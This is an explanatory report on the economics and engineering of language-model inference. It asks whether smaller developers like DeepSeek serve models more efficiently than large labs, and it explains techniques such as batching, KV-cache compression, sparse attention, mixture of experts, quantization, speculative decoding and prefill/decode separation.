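# Inference Efficiency in AI: Smaller Developers, Large Labs and Whether Compute Replaces Better Methods

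## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Inference efficiency is the amount of useful output an AI developer gets from a given quantity of hardware time, energy or money when it runs a trained model for its users. Engineers care about it because it largely determines what a service costs. The public has come to care because the hardware sits in data centers, which companies are building on a very large scale. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the credit-rating group Fitch expected the five largest cloud companies to spend $750 billion on data center construction in 2026, three-quarters of it for AI. It also cites a Heatmap survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centers in their own communities.

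A popular argument holds that small developers optimise while large labs buy more chips, and that the large labs should copy the small ones and avoid much of this construction. It took shape in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company attached to a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model. Fortune (2026) recalled that DeepSeek's models matched American ones and that the company claimed to have trained them on a tiny budget. Nvidia, which makes the most advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, US utilities and policymakers began to ask whether data centers would need all the new power supply being planned. An opinion piece in The Hill warned that American AI infrastructure could end up idle, like the giant steel mills that US companies kept building while others found cheaper methods. People were still giving this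 advice in June 2026, when the headline of *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* (Hale, 2026) added that American AI companies "could learn a thing or two".

### The four premises

The argument runs together four claims, and a person can hold some of them without the rest:

1. Smaller developers use computing hardware more efficiently than large labs do.
2. Large labs rely on scale instead of efficiency.
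3. More hardware and better methods are alternative routes to the same result.
4. Better methods would therefore remove the need for many new data centers.

Determining whether smaller developers lead requires comparable figures for both groups on how much output they get from an hour of chip time and what level of ability their models reach with a given amount of training. The history of the techniques is also relevant, since a company can run an efficient service using techniques that others developed. Low prices are weak evidence of efficiency because a price includes the seller's profit or loss.

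The claim about large labs holds only if they buy more compute (processing capacity) instead of using better methods. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the congressional commission on US–China economic and security relations, describes the leading US labs as investing in models that need a great deal of compute and betting that superior hardware will pay off. Spending alone doesn't settle the claim, because a lab can buy a million chips and also use each of them well. The evidence has to come from how large labs run their hardware and how fast their own costs fall. Motive is a poor guide because Chinese developers and large labs both have strong reasons to economise. Washington began to cut China off from the best AI chips in 2022, and a lab with a compute bill of several billion dollars saves tens of millions by cutting it by one percent.

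The useful evidence on whether hardware and methods are interchangeable comes from experiments that try an old and a new method at several scales. If the new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, a small developer who has it can match a larger rival who lacks it. If the gain grows with scale, the developer with the most chips gains the most from the method and has strong reason to want both more chips and the better method. People disagreed about this from the start. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* (2025) presented DeepSeek's results as the apparent collapse of the belief that massive computing power is the only route to artificial general intelligence. The article also quoted OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's reply, "I would never bet against compute".

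The last claim is about demand. The total hardware needed is the amount of use multiplied by the hardware each use takes, so halving the hardware per use halves the total only if use stays the same. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described usage as rising faster than compute costs were falling, an effect economists call rebound. Testing the claim therefore requires a record of what users and companies did after earlier efficiency gains. According to Brookings, the industry was back at full speed less than six months after the doubts of January 2025. That recovery shows what investors believed, but not whether they were right.

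### Training, serving and the two stages of a reply

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, often hundreds of billions. Text enters and leaves as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

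Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Later rounds reward good answers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in this process. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative guess ten times as high for o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report. Developing a model also takes compute beyond the final training run. Epoch AI found that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

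Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time someone sends a request. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and R&D.

A model answers a request in two stages, which strain the hardware in different ways. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description. In the first stage, prefill, the model reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, and the limit is how much arithmetic it can do per second. The work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length, so going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens quadruples it.

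During decode, the model writes the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. At each step, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which holds the intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. It does relatively little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed is the limit, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) also explains, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Many techniques for cheaper serving are designed to reduce this idle time.

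A provider's customers determine how much of each stage it has to handle. In 2024 usage records compiled by Agrawal and colleagues, conversation requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud had a median of 928 prompt tokens and 41 reply tokens, while coding requests had 1,928 and 8. Moonshot's Chinese service Kimi had a median of 6,345 prompt tokens and 30 reply tokens. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since shifted the balance toward decode. Providers usually price input and output separately, and output costs more. OpenAI, for example, listed GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens.

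### Four measures of efficiency

People who call a model "efficient" may mean any of four things.

Capability per unit of training compute is how capable a model is relative to the FLOP a developer uses to train it. It does not directly affect what the model costs to run afterwards.

Tokens per chip-hour measures how much output a provider gets from its hardware while serving. The figure means little without a limit on waiting time, since a provider can often raise it by making each user wait longer. Agrawal and colleagues note that the published results for LoongServe, a system built for very long prompts, imply waits of thousands of seconds or more before the first token appears. The figure also depends on the kind of request. They cite earlier work in which tuning a system for one workload lowered its performance on another by up to a factor of two.

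Price per token is what the customer pays. It reflects the provider's hardware costs, but also its margin and its appetite for losses.

Cost per completed task is the whole bill for getting a job done, failed attempts included. If a request takes n_in input tokens and n_out output tokens, at prices p_in and p_out, one attempt costs

c = p_in × n_in + p_out × n_out

and if a share s of attempts succeed, each completed task costs c / s.

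An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Two models, Alder and Birch, each solve half of the same set of programming tasks. Alder writes 60,000 tokens per attempt and Birch writes 20,000. For simplicity, the example leaves out prompt tokens.

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute used to reach this level | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Alder |
| Tokens per chip-hour | 2 million | 4 million | Birch |
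| Price per million tokens | $2 | $3 | Alder |
| Cost per completed task | $0.24 | $0.12 | Birch |

Alder's developer trained its model more economically than Birch's and charges less per token, but customers pay twice as much for a completed task with Alder. Alder also uses six times as much chip time per task, 3.6 minutes compared with 36 seconds for Birch. The price gap is smaller than the gap in chip time because Birch's owner takes a larger profit margin. Chip time per completed task is the figure that matters for estimating demand for data centers, but outsiders can rarely observe it.

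Real models with lower listed prices can also cost more to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price produced the higher bill. In a revised version of the paper (2026), with twelve sets of tasks, the figure is 32%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the tasks, $643 against $527.

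The cause was mostly thinking tokens, which a reasoning model writes before its visible answer and which providers bill as output. Both models correctly answered one probability question about a lottery, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made Gemini, the nominally cheaper model, two and a half times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of thinking tokens to zero and reranked the models, 70% of the reversals disappeared. Their totals include wrong answers, so they measure cost per attempt and still need to be divided by the success rate.

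This matters for smaller developers, many of which publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that, in an earlier generation of models, open-weight ones used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, sometimes enough to cancel out the open-weight models' lower price per token.

Newer tests that report both quality and cost do not rank models consistently. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 long engineering tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million tokens per attempt and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million, yet Fable cost less ($105 against $235) and scored higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $1.37 per attempt and scored 12.4%, against Fable's 54.6%. It had no clear price advantage at that level of quality, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored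 14.7% for about the same money when Cole and colleagues cut its working time to a thirty-second of the limit. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests plans for changing a company, favours DeepSeek much more: its model delivered about 77% of the value of Astra's plans at one-thirtieth of the cost per run. Both tests use the prices customers pay, so their results cannot distinguish an efficient provider from one with thin margins.

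"AI is getting cheaper" can mean more than one thing. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, the cost of reaching a given overall score has fallen sharply. But the cost of a fully correct answer to a given question has risen, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

### Large labs and smaller developers

In this report, "large" and "small" describe how much compute a developer has. A large lab has compute on the scale of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These estimates have wide ranges, with DeepMind's running from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

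A smaller developer has roughly a tenth of that or less. The threshold follows *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which uses "compute-poor" for labs with about a tenth of the compute of those at the frontier, the highest level of capability any model has reached. The paper mainly compares spending, noting that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending for 2025 at $6.8 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to research and training and $2.7 billion to inference. MiniMax spent $180 million in the first three quarters of the year, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, spent $192 million in the first half. At a constant rate, those come to $240 million and $384 million for the full year, so Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as the two combined. The ratio was lower if the two Chinese companies sped up their spending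 late in the year. Their numbers come from the documents they published when they went public in January 2026, while Anthropic's rest on press reports and an estimate based on its gross margin. But the threshold applies to each developer separately, and on the same annual basis Anthropic outspent Zhipu about 18 times and MiniMax about 28 times, which are larger gaps than any plausible error could close.

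Zhipu spent only $9 million of its $192 million on inference, or less than 5%, while Anthropic spent about 40%. Other companies can host Zhipu's open-weight models, so a developer's own inference spending may cover only a small part of the hardware that runs its models.

None of these companies is small in the ordinary sense, and the gap between them and the large labs keeps changing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

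Many organizations don't fit neatly into either class. Some developers, such as SpaceXAI, fall between the two. It had the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025, a third of OpenAI's capacity. Universities and open-source groups produce serving software and research without selling a leading model. Chip makers design the hardware that everyone else tunes. Cloud firms own much of that hardware, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from them. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so even a complete change of habits at the large labs would probably not directly affect most of the hardware. Google is both a large lab and a cloud firm, since about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Agrawal and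 colleagues' work on how to measure serving systems came jointly from a university (the Georgia Institute of Technology), a cloud company's research arm (Microsoft Research) and a chip maker (Intel).

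## How the cost of running a language model is reduced

A provider's cost per token depends on what a chip costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

Most ways of making a language model cheaper to serve raise the number of tokens a chip produces per second. A chip that rents for $2 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about $0.56 per million. At 5,000 tokens a second, it makes 18 million an hour, and the cost falls to about $0.11 per million. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes the $2 rate for an Nvidia H100. In decode, the stage that generates the output, raising the speed usually means moving less data through the chip's memory for each token.

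### Sharing the weights among many users

The parameters that the chip fetches at each decode step are also called weights. For a short prompt and a model that fits on one chip, Erdil takes the time for a step to be the larger of two quantities:

step time = max( p × N / B , 2 × N × b / C )

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, B the memory speed in bytes per second, C the arithmetic speed in FLOP per second, and b the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. Reading the weights takes Np/B seconds. The arithmetic takes 2Nb/C seconds, because each request needs two operations per parameter. Only the arithmetic time grows with the number of users.

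An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory and performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, reading the weights takes 4.85 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip serving one user therefore uses its arithmetic units about 0.3% of the time, so it can serve more users at almost no extra cost.

| Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Cost per million tokens |
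|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 30 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 6,188 | $0.09 |
| 300 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 61,875 | $0.009 |
| 600 | 9.6 ms | 104 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

The two times are equal at a batch size of pC/(2B), which is about 300 here. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes every user wait longer and saves almost nothing.

These are ideal limits, and real services fall well short of them. The formula leaves out the KV cache, communication between chips and software delays. The delays alone can be large. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving one request at a time reached only 27% of its peak memory speed, against 81% for the much slower L4 chip. The H100 finished each small piece of work before the CPU could issue the next.

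On large models, waiting time becomes a constraint sooner. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, ran Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 64 of the company's chips. With a batch of 64, the system wrote 64 tokens for each user in 1.82 seconds and used 14% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. With a batch of 512, it took 6.0 seconds and used 33%. Chip time per token fell by a factor of 2.4, but each user waited 3.3 times as long. Only the smaller batch used 8-bit weights, which made it faster, so batching alone would have saved more chip time. The longer wait is acceptable for an overnight job but often too long for a chat service.

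Because prefill is already parallel, it has much less need of batching. One 2,048-token prompt used 43% of the same system's capacity.

### Shrinking the KV cache

Users can share one reading of the weights, but each request has its own KV cache. To see what the cache contains, it helps to know how a model relates tokens to one another, a calculation called attention. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the results determine how much of each earlier value it uses. Each layer of the model does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The cache holds the keys and values, so its size is

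bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, a head dimension of 128 and 2-byte numbers needs about 2.6 MB of KV cache per token if it has 64 KV heads, and about 0.33 MB if it has 8. A context of 100,000 tokens, the length of a long book or a long session with a coding agent, takes 262 GB with 64 heads and 33 GB with 8. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one user's 262 GB cache would fill more than three of them.

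The chip must also read all of this for every new token. At 3.3 terabytes a second and $2 an hour, this alone costs about $44 per million tokens with 64 heads and $5.50 with 8, and a larger batch doesn't reduce either figure. Erdil makes the same calculation for Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, and gets $6.06.

A large cache also keeps the batch small. If the 8-billion-parameter model in the table has 32 layers and 8 KV heads, its cache takes 0.13 MB per token. An H100 has 64 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 60 requests of 8,000 tokens each, not the 300 needed to make full use of the chip.

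**Shared heads.** The drop from 64 KV heads to 8 comes from grouped-query attention, in which the model keeps all its query heads but each group of them shares one set of keys and values. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted Google's T5-XXL model by averaging the key and value heads in each group and then training it further, using 5% of the original training compute. With eight groups, time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, and the average score on seven tasks fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Sharing a single head among all the queries was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but the score fell to 46.6 and training was sometimes unstable. Most of the tasks were summarisation, scored with a measure that Ainslie and colleagues call flawed, so they could have missed small losses in quality.

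Sharing heads also makes it harder to divide a model among chips. Pope and colleagues found that a PaLM with one shared head could handle contexts of 43,000 tokens at a batch size of 128 if they split the cache among chips by request, compared with 1,320 tokens for a version with separate heads. When they used the usual method of splitting the work by head, every chip needed its own copy of the shared head, and the limit fell to 660 tokens.

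**Latent attention.** Another approach compresses the keys and values themselves. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) describes how the model compresses each token's information into one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and caches only that. Each head still reads the vector in its own way, so the heads stay distinct. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token per layer, or 1,152 bytes. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that this is 57 times less than the model would need with a full set of 128 heads. The saving is smaller when compared with the many models that already share heads. In the 80-layer example, this vector would take 0.09 MB per token, 3.6 times less than with 8 shared heads.

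Latent attention requires extra arithmetic. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3's attention needs four times as much as an ordinary model's, enough for arithmetic to become the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. Latent attention also needs specially written chip code and a non-standard serving system, according to *Virtual Head Attention* (2026).

### Reading only part of the cache

Even a compressed cache grows with the context. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) estimates that attention accounts for 70–80% of the time per token when an ordinary model decodes with a 64,000-token context. Sparse attention reduces this time by using only the earlier tokens that seem relevant. In the version *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, a small, low-precision component called the indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score. The model then runs full attention on only the highest-scoring tokens,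 up to a fixed number.

*Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) measured how much faster attention runs on an H100 when a model uses only some of the tokens in a context of about 128,000. When the model used one token in a hundred, attention ran up to 4.17 times as fast in a model with separate heads, including the time spent selecting them. It ran 2.81 times as fast in a model with 8 shared heads, whose cache was already smaller.

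Reading a hundredth of the tokens yields much less than a hundredfold gain, partly because the indexer still has to look at all of them. In a test with a million-token prompt, *AttentionIndex* (2026) found that scoring and selection took 53% of prefill time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Sparse attention also doesn't reduce storage, because any earlier token may become relevant later. The test machine in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) had enough memory for only six simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens, or two of 195,000.

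DeepSeek's later models therefore combine selection with compression. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a model that merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. DeepSeek estimates that with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that also reuses cache entries across layers and stores them in 4 bits. The part of its cache that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token, so 100,000 tokens need 89 MB, compared with 33 GB in the example with 8 shared heads. A separate cache for the most recent tokens stays the same size however long the context gets. DeepSeek reports that the 4-bit cache reduces quality only marginally. But DeepSeek had to design and train the model around these methods, and another developer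 can't simply add them to a finished model.

### Using fewer parameters per token

In a mixture-of-experts model, much of each layer consists of separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so it needs about a thirty-third of the arithmetic per token that a conventional (dense) model of the same size would. The practical saving is smaller, because a dense model of equal ability could have fewer parameters. V4.1-Flash further reduces the computation for long prompts by having most prompt tokens skip most of the calculation in the upper half of its layers. As a result, it uses 8 billion of the 552 billion parameters in its main network per token when processing the prompt (prefill), and 16 billion when generating output (decode).

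The provider still has to store every expert. Even at 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro's weights take roughly 800 GB, as much memory as ten H100s have. Batching also works less well, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses one expert in s and the choices are random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch of b requests needs is

share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

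With s = 32, a single request uses 3% of the experts, 32 requests use 64% and 128 requests use 98%. At 128 requests the hardware reads nearly all the weights, but each expert processes only about four tokens. Balancing reading time and arithmetic therefore takes a batch about 32 times as large as in a dense model, or nearly 10,000 instead of the earlier figure of 300. To reach batches this large, providers spread the experts over many chips and pool the traffic of many users. DeepSeek uses groups of 64 to 128 chips for decode, according to *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, about DeepInfer, the serving software DeepSeek released in October 2026.

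### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Quantization converts the weights, and sometimes the intermediate results, to 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits halves the data the chip reads, and the chip can also do arithmetic faster if both the weights and the intermediate results use fewer bits.

Running a model at 8-bit precision reduces its quality very little. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found an 8-bit floating-point format "essentially lossless" on all its benchmarks. Storing the weights in four bits reduces quality a little more. According to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), it lowers scores by about one point on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and by up to four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

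How much speed is gained by storing a model's weights in fewer bits depends on the batch size. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* reports that 4-bit weights cut the time per token by a quarter to a half for small batches but made no difference at a batch size of 256. Pope and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with 8-bit weights, which roughly halved the cost of running PaLM when the goal was quick replies but saved little at large batch sizes. With large batches, the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic, and smaller weights did not speed that up because both systems still did the arithmetic in 16 bits.

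Eight-bit arithmetic is an obvious way to reduce the cost of running a language model, but it runs efficiently only on large calculations. In tests reported in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), an H100 GPU reached 7–12% of its peak 8-bit speed on the smallest matrices (grids of numbers) and up to 70% on the largest.

Quantization can help most when it lets a model fit on fewer chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which requires at least two 80 GB chips that constantly exchange results. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 35 GB and fits on one chip. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes that eliminating this exchange can save more than the lower precision itself does.

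### Packing and reusing the cache

A simple serving system reserves one continuous block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest reply allowed. Most replies are much shorter, so much of the block is wasted. Paged cache memory divides the space into small fixed-size pages and assigns them as a request grows, with a table recording where each page is. If a system reserves space for 8,000 tokens per request and the average request uses 1,000, paging lets nearly eight times as many requests fit, with at most one partly empty page for each. The saving shrinks as requests get closer to the maximum length. Paging does not change the model's answers, but the attention code has to gather data from scattered places in memory.

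Prefix caching avoids repeated prefill. When two requests begin with the same text, the keys and values for that text are identical, so the system can store them after the first request and reuse them for the second. This greatly helps agents, which typically send the whole history of a task back to the model after every action. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, a model without prefix caching processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 2.55 million. With prefix caching, it processes each token once, for a total of 100,000, or about 25 times fewer. A service whose users send short, unrelated questions saves very little from prefix caching.

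Prefix caching requires storing and moving data. At 0.33 MB per token, the agent's history occupies 33 GB, which is expensive to keep for hours in case the user returns. At V4.1-Flash's rate it is closer to 0.1 GB, so a smaller cache also makes prefix caching cheaper. 腾讯科技 reports that DeepSeek recommends keeping caches for at least 72 hours. V4.1-Flash also leaves its recent-token cache out of long-term storage and approximately rebuilds it by rereading the last stretch of text, with what DeepSeek calls negligible loss. The follow-up request should ideally go to the machine that holds the cache. If that machine is busy, the system has to move the cache or make the user wait, as *Crossflow* (2026) describes.

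### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one token when memory is the limit. The system goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the large model gives the token and q is the probability the small model gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and replaces the rejected token using a rule that corrects for the small model's errors. In theory, the output has exactly the same distribution as the large model's, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Speculative Decoding* that rounding differences can change individual replies in practice.

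Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens produced per round is (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α), where α is the probability that the large model accepts each draft token and γ is the number of tokens in the draft. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, a round produces 2.95 tokens on average. If each draft token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, so decoding runs about 2.5 times as fast.

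Speculative decoding helps less as the batch grows, because requests use up the idle capacity and rejected drafts begin to displace useful work. Liu and colleagues tested EAGLE, a speculative decoding method, in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, the speed-up fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. For agents, *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speed-up of more than 2.5 times for a single request, but above a batch of 32, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding.

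The speedup from speculative decoding doesn't always shrink as batches grow. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model gained more at large batches than at small ones, while the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick gained less. Long contexts also favour speculative decoding, because their caches are so large that reading them from memory remains the bottleneck even with many users.

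A system can waste less computation by adjusting the draft length to the load. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained component that estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted, and the server checks fewer drafted tokens when it is busy. On DeepSeek's live traffic, users of the smaller V4 model received tokens 60–85% faster at the same total output. The baseline already drafted one token ahead, so the gain over plain decoding should be larger. DeepSeek had kept to one token because longer fixed drafts reduced total output under heavy load. The method requires training a second model and using a more complicated scheduler.

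### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When one chip handles both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can delay other replies already in progress. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that long prompts made the slowest 1% of decode steps about 4.9 times slower. Providers can avoid this by running prefill on one group of machines and sending the finished cache to another group for decode. This also lets them choose different hardware and batch sizes for each stage. DeepSeek, for example, runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip servers and keeps its large groups of chips for decode.

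Fish Audio, which makes speech models, tested a pair of chips, one for prefill and one for decode. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), the pair carried 24 audio streams per chip without gaps, compared with about 10 for chips that did both jobs. In a trial on live traffic, the decode chips carried about twice as many streams as the combined ones, but this doesn't count the prefill chips, so the saving on the whole system was smaller.

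Separation can also fail. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested it within a single server, 30 short requests didn't finish in six minutes, though a combined setup handled the same load in seconds. The paper concludes that separation needs several servers and a fast dedicated network. But Fish Audio made separation work inside one server, which suggests that how the cache is transferred matters more than the number of servers. Its system wrote the cache directly from one chip's memory to the other's, while the failed test repeatedly spilled data into the server's slower main memory.

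The benefit of separation also depends on the mix of requests. In the simulations in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), separation lowered total output when prompts and replies were of equal length. It raised output when prompts were much longer, by up to 1.92 times in a version that also split the decode work between different chips. The gain shrank again with very long prompts because the decode chips did not have enough work. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), another simulation study, also found the largest benefits with long prompts. It found that the best ratio of prefill to decode machines changed with the model and the speed target. A provider that fixes the ratio has to keep spare capacity in both groups.

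### Training a smaller model

While these techniques all make a given model cheaper to run, distillation replaces it with a smaller one. The developer has a large model write answers, or give its probabilities for each next token, and trains the small model to match them. The small model usually performs better than it would have with ordinary training, but it seldom matches the large model on every task.

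A distilled model is cheaper to run because it is smaller than the model it learned from. Pope and colleagues found that with large batches the cost per token was proportional to the number of parameters. Market prices from 2024 that Erdil cites show a somewhat smaller gap. The same provider charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and $0.90 for Llama 3 70B, a ratio of 4.5 for a ninefold difference in size. These prices don't show how distillation affects quality, since a small model costs the same to run however its developer trained it. Distillation adds costs before release, when the large model generates the training material and the small one learns from it.

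Using a smaller model isn't always the best way to reduce inference time. In Ainslie and colleagues' tests, the full-size model with shared heads was faster than the much smaller T5-Large (0.28 seconds per sample versus 0.37) and scored higher (47.1 versus 46.0).

### Why the gains do not multiply

Speed-ups reported in separate papers cannot simply be multiplied together when the techniques shorten the same part of the work. Suppose a decode step takes 10 milliseconds, half of it spent reading the cache. Shared heads that shrink the cache eightfold cut the step to 5.63 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.78. Sparse attention that reads a tenth of the original cache cuts it to 5.5 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.82. Multiplying the two gives 3.2, but using both techniques cuts the step only to 5.06 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.98, because neither shortens the other half of the step. This is consistent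 with the measured gain from sparse attention, which fell from 4.17 to 2.81 once heads were shared.

Techniques may also compete for the same spare capacity. Batching and speculative decoding both use idle arithmetic units, and *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out that the idle capacity limits how much speculation can gain. Latent attention also uses some of that capacity to make the cache smaller.

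Other methods work better when combined. A smaller cache leaves room for a larger batch, so each read of the weights serves more users. Four-bit weights also free memory for a larger batch. The only reliable way to know their combined effect is to measure the complete system on the requests it will receive.

### How much traffic a provider needs

Shared heads, smaller models and 4-bit weights help even a provider with a handful of users, and 4-bit weights help such a provider most. Speculative decoding also usually works best with light traffic. Batching, by contrast, saves nothing until there are requests to combine. A mixture-of-experts model needs many more requests to keep every expert busy, and 8-bit arithmetic needs large batches to run near its full speed. Running prefill and decode on separate machines requires fast connections between the two groups and enough traffic to keep both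 busy.

Serving therefore has economies of scale. In the earlier table, a chip with 300 users produces tokens at a tenth of the cost of one with 30. But once a provider has enough requests to fill one well-sized group of chips, it grows by adding similar groups, each with about the same cost per token. In Erdil's full model, which includes communication delays and customers' willingness to pay for speed, an efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 H100s and a batch of 247. That batch is far smaller than the thousands of requests that the simple formula implies for a mixture of experts, because customers want fast replies. A large lab with hundreds of such groups can smooth out peaks in demand and spread its engineering costs more widely, but a smaller developer with a popular model can run each group about as efficiently.

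## Who invented the techniques that make serving cheaper

Google researchers and university groups published most of the basic techniques for cheap serving. Smaller developers have added important ones since 2024, mainly for shrinking and managing the KV cache. This history is relevant to the claim that large labs rely on scale instead of better methods, but it can't show who runs the most efficient service today.

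Who gets credit for a technique depends on what counts as inventing it. One group may publish an idea, another may make it practical years later, and a company that did neither may be the first to use it to serve millions of users.

### Google's work on model design and decoding

In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton, at MIT and the University of Toronto, proposed the mixture of experts, which divides a problem among several small networks, called experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a layer that sends each token to only a few experts. Most of the team worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and Hinton was again a co-author.

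Earlier attempts to save computation by switching off parts of a network had run into hardware problems, including that chips are slow at branching and that each expert, or subnetwork, receives only a small batch of inputs. Shazeer and colleagues combined the batches from all their chips so that each expert processed a larger one. They also added a training penalty to stop the router, which assigns inputs to experts, from relying on the same few. One of their language models beat the best published result with 6% of the computation per word, after the same number of passes through the training text.

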